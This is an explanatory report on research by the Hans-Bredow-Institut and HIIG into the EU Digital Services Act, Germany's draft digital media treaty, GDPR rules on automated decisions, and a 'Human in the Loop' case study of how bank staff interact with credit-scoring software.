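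Ceuta makes a good test case, but HIIG's description comes from an event announcement, not a study, and doesn't show how many people set out because of something they saw online. The crowds at the border may have added to the rumours as much as they resulted from them.

The other sessions were about who enforces the law. The programme compared the national regulators of Germany, Poland and the Netherlands, and ended with Ukraine, which is adapting its rules to EU law during a war.

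### Is the DSA censorship?

The DSA has also caused conflict with the United States. In a July 2025 report, Republican staff of the House Judiciary Committee called it a tool of global censorship. They argued that large platforms tend to use one set of rules worldwide, so European pressure also affects what Americans can say. Critics also object that some of the "systemic risks" platforms must reduce are vague, such as harm to civic discourse, which can involve legal speech. Because the possible fines are so large, a cautious company might remove more than the law requires.

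Kettemann and Schulz rejected the charge of censorship in a 2026 newspaper article. HIIG took up the dispute that October in *Between accusations of censorship and platform power*, and the DSA Research Network held an online event about it, HBI's *The Digital Services Act as a Source of Transatlantic Tensions*.

The text of the DSA partly supports them. It leaves the definition of illegal speech to other EU laws and the member states. People who worry about censorship by companies should also welcome the rights it gives users against platforms, including when a platform removes a legal post under its own rules.

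But the critics' point about fines closely resembles what Schulz said about the NetzDG in 2018. If the threat of a fine could make platforms delete too much then, it could do so now. The DSA's appeal procedures reduce that danger, but only for users who appeal. "Censorship" is too strong a word for the law as written. Evidence is needed to tell whether the DSA leads platforms to remove too much legal speech, and that will depend partly on how the Commission uses its power over systemic risks.

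### Germany's next media treaty

The German states, which are responsible for media law, now want to influence what platforms show people as well as what they remove. In October 2025 their Broadcasting Commission adopted the key points of a two-part reform (Meese, 2025, *Broadcasting Commission publishes key points for new state digital media treaty*). In November 2026 HBI published a statement on the draft of the second part (Schulz, Dreyer and colleagues, 2026, *Stellungnahme zum Diskussionsentwurf der Rundfunkkommission für einen Digitalen Medien-Staatsvertrag Teil 2*). Kettemann and Mast are among its five authors.

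The draft would require platforms to allow links to journalism free of charge and forbid them from making posts with such links harder to find. It would also reserve space in people's feeds for media with "public value" status, which depends on things like spending on news and local reporting. At least one recommendation in five would have to come from these media, although the states haven't settled the exact share, according to *Neue Regeln für große Plattformen* (2026), an article in the trade union ver.di's magazine Menschen Machen Medien. Users could switch the feature off.

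Media lawyers outside HBI are divided on the details. Jan Christopher Kalbhenn wants the states to try the quota and says the criteria involve no political judgement. Jörg Frederik Ferreau objects to automatically giving the status to some media, such as all public broadcasters' programmes. He thinks this could violate the constitution's guarantee of equal treatment, and would prefer regulators to check each case.

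The option to switch the quota off makes it much less intrusive, but many people never change their settings, so it could still have a large effect on what they see. The quota would also have to fit with the DSA, which already sets EU-wide rules for recommendation systems.

Other parts of the draft go further and could force platforms to open their advertising or distribution business to competitors, or even to split up. ver.di supports this, as Menschen Machen Medien's *Marktmacht von Big Tech begrenzen* (2026) reported. The states also plan to move decisions on youth protection and media concentration from expert commissions to the heads of the state media authorities. That plan has drawn criticism, according to Menschen Machen Medien's *Medienaufsicht regelt* (2026). The same authorities would award public-value status, and so help decide which media get a guaranteed place in people's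 feeds.

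## What has their joint research found about automated decisions?

The DSA doesn't let platforms leave users' complaints entirely to software. EU data protection law takes a similar approach to decisions about loans, jobs or insurance, and researchers from HBI and HIIG have studied how well that works. Using software to make or prepare such decisions is called automated decision-making. The usual safeguard is a "human in the loop", a person who takes part in the process and can change the result.

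### What the law forbids

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly serious way. It allows exceptions if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, people can ask for a human to intervene, give their view and contest the decision.

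The Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, commissioned Schulz and Stephan Dreyer of HBI to find out how much protection this offers. Their study came out in German as *Was bringt die Datenschutz-Grundverordnung für automatisierte Entscheidungssysteme?* (Dreyer and Schulz, 2018), a month before the GDPR took effect, and in English as *The General Data Protection Regulation and Automated Decision-making* (Dreyer and Schulz, 2019).

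They concluded that Article 22 of the GDPR prohibits very little. Their summary on Völkerrechtsblog, *The GDPR and algorithmic decision-making* (2019), says the prohibition doesn't cover software that only makes recommendations, even though people may follow these more or less unquestioningly. The exceptions, above all consent, narrow it further.

Where the GDPR permits a fully automated decision, it gives the individual a right to know that software made the decision, to learn about the "logic involved" and to have a human check the result. But these rights do little for groups. Suppose a lender's software rejects people from one district more often than people elsewhere with the same income. A rejected applicant can ask about her own data, but she can't see everyone else's, and neither she nor an independent expert has a right to examine the whole system. The rights therefore can't uncover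 discrimination against whole groups, as HBI explained in *General Data Protection Regulation Falls Short of Algorithms and Artificial Intelligence*. They also don't protect wider social goals such as pluralism.

Dreyer and Schulz suggested that data protection authorities require a risk assessment for every automated decision system, including those outside Article 22. They also proposed confidential inspections, which would protect companies' secrets, and more use of consumer protection and competition law.

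### The SCHUFA ruling and the AI Act

The study analysed a law that courts had barely begun to interpret. In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice partly settled how the law applies to recommendations in its *OQ v Land Hessen* ruling (CJEU, 2023). The case concerned Schufa, a German credit agency that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. Schufa calculates the score, but a bank decides on the loan, so it was unclear whether the score itself counted as a decision.

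The German court that referred the case had said that banks refuse applicants with a poor score "in almost all cases", as Verfassungsblog (2023) reported. The EU court held that the agency itself makes an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on its score. Otherwise, companies could have avoided Article 22 by splitting the work between them, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *CJEU rules that a credit score constitutes automated decision making*. The EU court didn't ban scoring, but it left the German court to examine whether Germany's own law on scoring provides a valid exception.

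The EU's AI Act classes AI that assesses people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Under Article 14, the makers of high-risk systems must design them so that people can understand their limits, stay alert to the danger of trusting them too much, and override them. Organisations that use them must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority.

These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest. A separate duty to make sure staff understand the AI they use has applied since 2 February 2025.

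### What is a meaningful explanation?

The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision but doesn't define the phrase. HBI and HIIG took up the question in The Ethics of Digitalisation, a two-year project they began in 2020 under the patronage of Germany's president, Frank-Walter Steinmeier. HIIG coordinated the project and the Stiftung Mercator funded it. HBI's *Global Dialogue on the Ethics of Digitalisation* lists HBI as a partner alongside Harvard's Berkman Klein Center and the Digital Asia Hub. But Digital Asia Hub's *The Ethics of Digitalisation* (2022) names only HIIG and those two as leaders, so HBI's role may have been smaller.

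The project brought researchers together for "research sprints", clinics and workshops in several parts of the world. The first sprint, on how platforms use software to moderate content, produced three policy briefs calling for more transparency and accountability, according to HIIG's *International researchers call for accountability and transparency regarding algorithmic content moderation* (2020).

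A five-day clinic on explainable AI led to a more detailed paper, *What to explain when explaining is difficult* (Asghari, Birner and colleagues, 2022). Kettemann and Schulz were among its 13 authors, who came from law, design and computer science. They argued that an explanation is meaningful if it allows the person affected to challenge the decision. It should describe the structure and sequence of the data processing, but the company doesn't necessarily have to disclose every technical detail.

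By law, the company must give this explanation to the person affected, who may have no technical knowledge. In HIIG's report *Explaining AI* (2022), Asghari and colleagues thought other people needed explanations too. In a post about the report, Vincent Hofmann gave the example of a clinic, where a patient needs to know why the software reached a particular result about her, while the radiologist needs to know how it works in general. Groups that support people affected by automated decisions also need a general explanation, because they may be able to spot problems that no single patient would notice.

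Computer scientists often explain a complex model by building a simpler one that approximates it, or by highlighting the parts of an image that seem to have mattered most. These methods may not show how the original model reached its result. The report therefore recommended documenting the data and design choices from the start. Hofmann conceded that documentation alone was unlikely to enable someone to appeal, so the report is clearer about who needs an explanation than about what it should contain.

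The EU Court of Justice has since made the duty more concrete, ruling in 2025 (C-203/22) that people must be able to understand which of their data a company used and how.

### How the researchers studied lending

The Human in the Loop project is about what people can do before a decision is made, whereas explanations help afterwards. Schulz leads the project at HIIG with funding from the Stiftung Mercator, and it runs from October 2023 to September 2027. The project has four planned case studies, and the first was on consumer lending in Germany.

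The main result so far is *Crediting Humans* (Züger, Mahlow and colleagues, 2025), a paper for a computer science conference on fairness and accountability. Six of its seven authors, including Schulz and Kettemann, listed HIIG as their affiliation, and the seventh listed the University of Hamburg. None listed HBI, although it has its own page about the project.

The researchers worked in three rounds. They first used published sources to map everyone involved in a loan and the software they use. They then discussed lending with 13 experts from banks, credit agencies, research and consumer groups. Finally, they held 13 interviews with 19 experts, ten of whom worked for lenders. The others included debt advisers, lawyers and staff of Schufa and the financial regulator BaFin. After each round, the researchers corrected the map and looked for political, economic, social, technological, environmental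 and legal factors that could affect the people making decisions.

The researchers found that many people influence a loan decision at different stages, from the managers who set the software's rules to the applicant who fills in the form. They had expected to find a single person checking a machine.

### One loan application

Take a man who has accepted a severance payment and will start drawing his pension in ten months. A bank adviser told the researchers about a couple in this situation. Suppose he asks his bank for 20,000 euros to replace his heating:

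1. He enters his income, spending and debts, either online or with a clerk's help. The form may have no space to mention his future pension.
2. The bank's software combines his answers with his account history and a Schufa score. It then applies the managers' rules and produces a green, yellow or red light.
3. The clerk sees the light. She could look up the score and other details, but the system doesn't show them automatically, and clerks rarely check.

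What she can do next depends on the colour, according to the project's report for the industry, *Human in the Loop im Feld Kreditvergabe* (Züger, Mahlow and colleagues, 2025):

| Light | What the clerk can do | What usually settles the case |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Approve the loan | The software's result |
| Yellow | Add a recommendation, which isn't binding | A risk analyst's judgment |
| Red | Refuse the loan or point out special circumstances | The software's result, unless someone reopens the case |

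The man currently has no regular income, so he will probably get a red light. If the clerk understands his situation, she may be able to start a manual process that bypasses the software. He can also ask for another review. If he applies online and doesn't know he can ask for another review, he may be refused even though he could afford the loan.

A yellow light would lead to a much more serious review. Risk analysts typically decide only one or two cases a day. They see the software's rating and all the other information the bank has, and can approve a loan despite a bad rating or refuse one despite a good rating.

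When the clerk just passes on a red light, the human review is only a formality. Züger and colleagues interpret the SCHUFA ruling to mean that such a decision is still fully automated. Their interpretation goes slightly beyond the ruling, which was about the credit agency and not a bank's own staff, but it fits the court's reasoning.

The conference paper describes clerks as having a mandate to override the software, but according to the industry report, they had practically no discretion over green and red lights. Both accounts can be true if clerks may take unusual cases out of the system but can't change the result of an ordinary one.

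### What shapes the human's part?

The researchers identified seven factors concerning the staff and seven concerning the software, as well as outside influences such as the law and a shortage of skilled workers. Some of these factors affect whether employees dare to disagree with the software. Employees who fear serious consequences for a mistake are safer following its recommendation. Bonuses also matter, because someone rewarded for loan volume has more reason to take risks than someone rewarded for accurate forecasts.

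Other factors affect whether staff can recognise a mistake. The banks' software followed fixed rules and, according to the interviewees, didn't use machine learning, yet some employees called it AI and overestimated what it could do. (Software this simple may not count as AI under the AI Act, in which case the rules on human oversight wouldn't apply.) Banks also learn mostly from one kind of error, because they can see when a borrower fails to repay but not whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.

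An employee's experience can help or harm the applicant. It helped parents on parental leave get a mortgage after an employee suggested handling their case manually. But one adviser had often heard colleagues reject a business because another company in the same industry had once defaulted. A researcher recalled a lender saying it would refuse even a consumer loan that looked sound if the employee had a bad gut feeling.

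Züger and colleagues recommend that software pass uncertain cases to people, as the yellow light does, and that banks allow exceptions for unusual ones. They also want staff and customers to understand the process better. If banks automate further, applicants could become the only humans in the loop, unable to describe their circumstances on the form and with nobody to ask.

The industry report also found a gap in the law. Germany's General Equal Treatment Act makes it easier for victims of discrimination to sue, but it rarely covers loans that involve a credit check. The researchers want to extend it to consumer credit. Some bank employees acknowledged problems such as age discrimination, while others thought the process was free of discrimination.

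A newer EU directive on consumer credit, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, prohibits unjustified discrimination. It also entitles applicants to a clear explanation and human intervention when software processes their data to assess their creditworthiness. But one interviewee saw banking supervisors increasingly preferring automated processes to human discretion, so lenders may face pressure both to automate decisions and to keep humans involved.

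### How strong is the evidence?

The interviews are good evidence of how lending works internally, which outsiders rarely see. They can't show how often staff override the software or whether the applicants in those cases repay their loans. The researchers didn't compare human decisions with fully automated ones, and they warn that practice at other lenders may differ.

The sample was also narrower than it looks. At least four of the 19 interviewees worked for one bank, HypoVereinsbank. A comparison with the industry report shows that four of the seven long quotations in the conference paper come from one adviser there. He works with business customers, although the study is about consumer loans. Bank employees also had a reason to stress the value of human expertise, since further automation could threaten their jobs.

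The paper's map of the process is more convincing than its conclusion that human knowledge is "indispensable" in lending. Special cases need some way around the current software, but better forms could solve part of the problem, for example with a field for future income.

### Does adding a person make decisions fairer?

A common worry is that people over-rely on computers, accepting their answers without thinking. Hofmann wrote in 2022 that people working with automated decisions tend to follow them in almost 100 per cent of cases. The lending study suggests that the remedy depends on why people follow the computer. Training may help a clerk who trusts a red light too much, but a clerk whose bank gives her no choice needs more authority.

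Other research also suggests that independent judgment can be valuable. Tian Lu of Arizona State University described a field experiment in which loan officers made better decisions when they didn't automatically agree with AI. Both lenders and borrowers sometimes benefited, according to ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026).

*Second Opinions* examines the American online lender LendingClub, which randomly selected some borrowers for human checks. These borrowers paid higher interest rates than unchecked borrowers with the same visible credit profile. The increases helped predict who would default, beyond what the AI had predicted, so the staff had apparently noticed real risks. The rates could still be unfair, because two borrowers who looked identical on paper could pay different rates if the lender had checked only one of them.

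A human can also make a service more attractive without improving it. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025), a field experiment on investment advice, found that customers valued human involvement largely for its emotional appeal, not because they thought it made the advice better. If borrowers react the same way, a clerk who only passes on the software's answer could make an unfair refusal easier to accept.

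Together, these studies give some support to the claim that people can improve lending decisions when they actually exercise judgment, but much less to the claim that adding a person makes decisions fairer. The industry report calls it a misunderstanding to think that a human adds value regardless of their role in the process.

### After the lending study

The second case study covered content moderation, where software often flags posts and people make the final decision. After three rounds of discussion with experts in 2025, the team published a code of conduct, *Strengthening Trust* (Kettemann, Mosene and colleagues, 2025). According to HBI, Kettemann presented it that November to European regulators, including the national authorities that enforce the DSA. The code is voluntary, so its effect will depend on whether platforms adopt it.

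The third case study is about pilots and automated cockpits. The researchers planned to publish recommendations from March 2026, but the publication list on HIIG's *Human in the Loop?* page includes none on aviation. The 2026 entries are a conference paper on content moderation by Maurice Stenzel and Kettemann, and an article by Stenzel on what health care can learn from the project.

The team eventually wants to produce a general classification of the factors that make human involvement effective. It has said that it cannot draw firm conclusions until all four case studies are complete.
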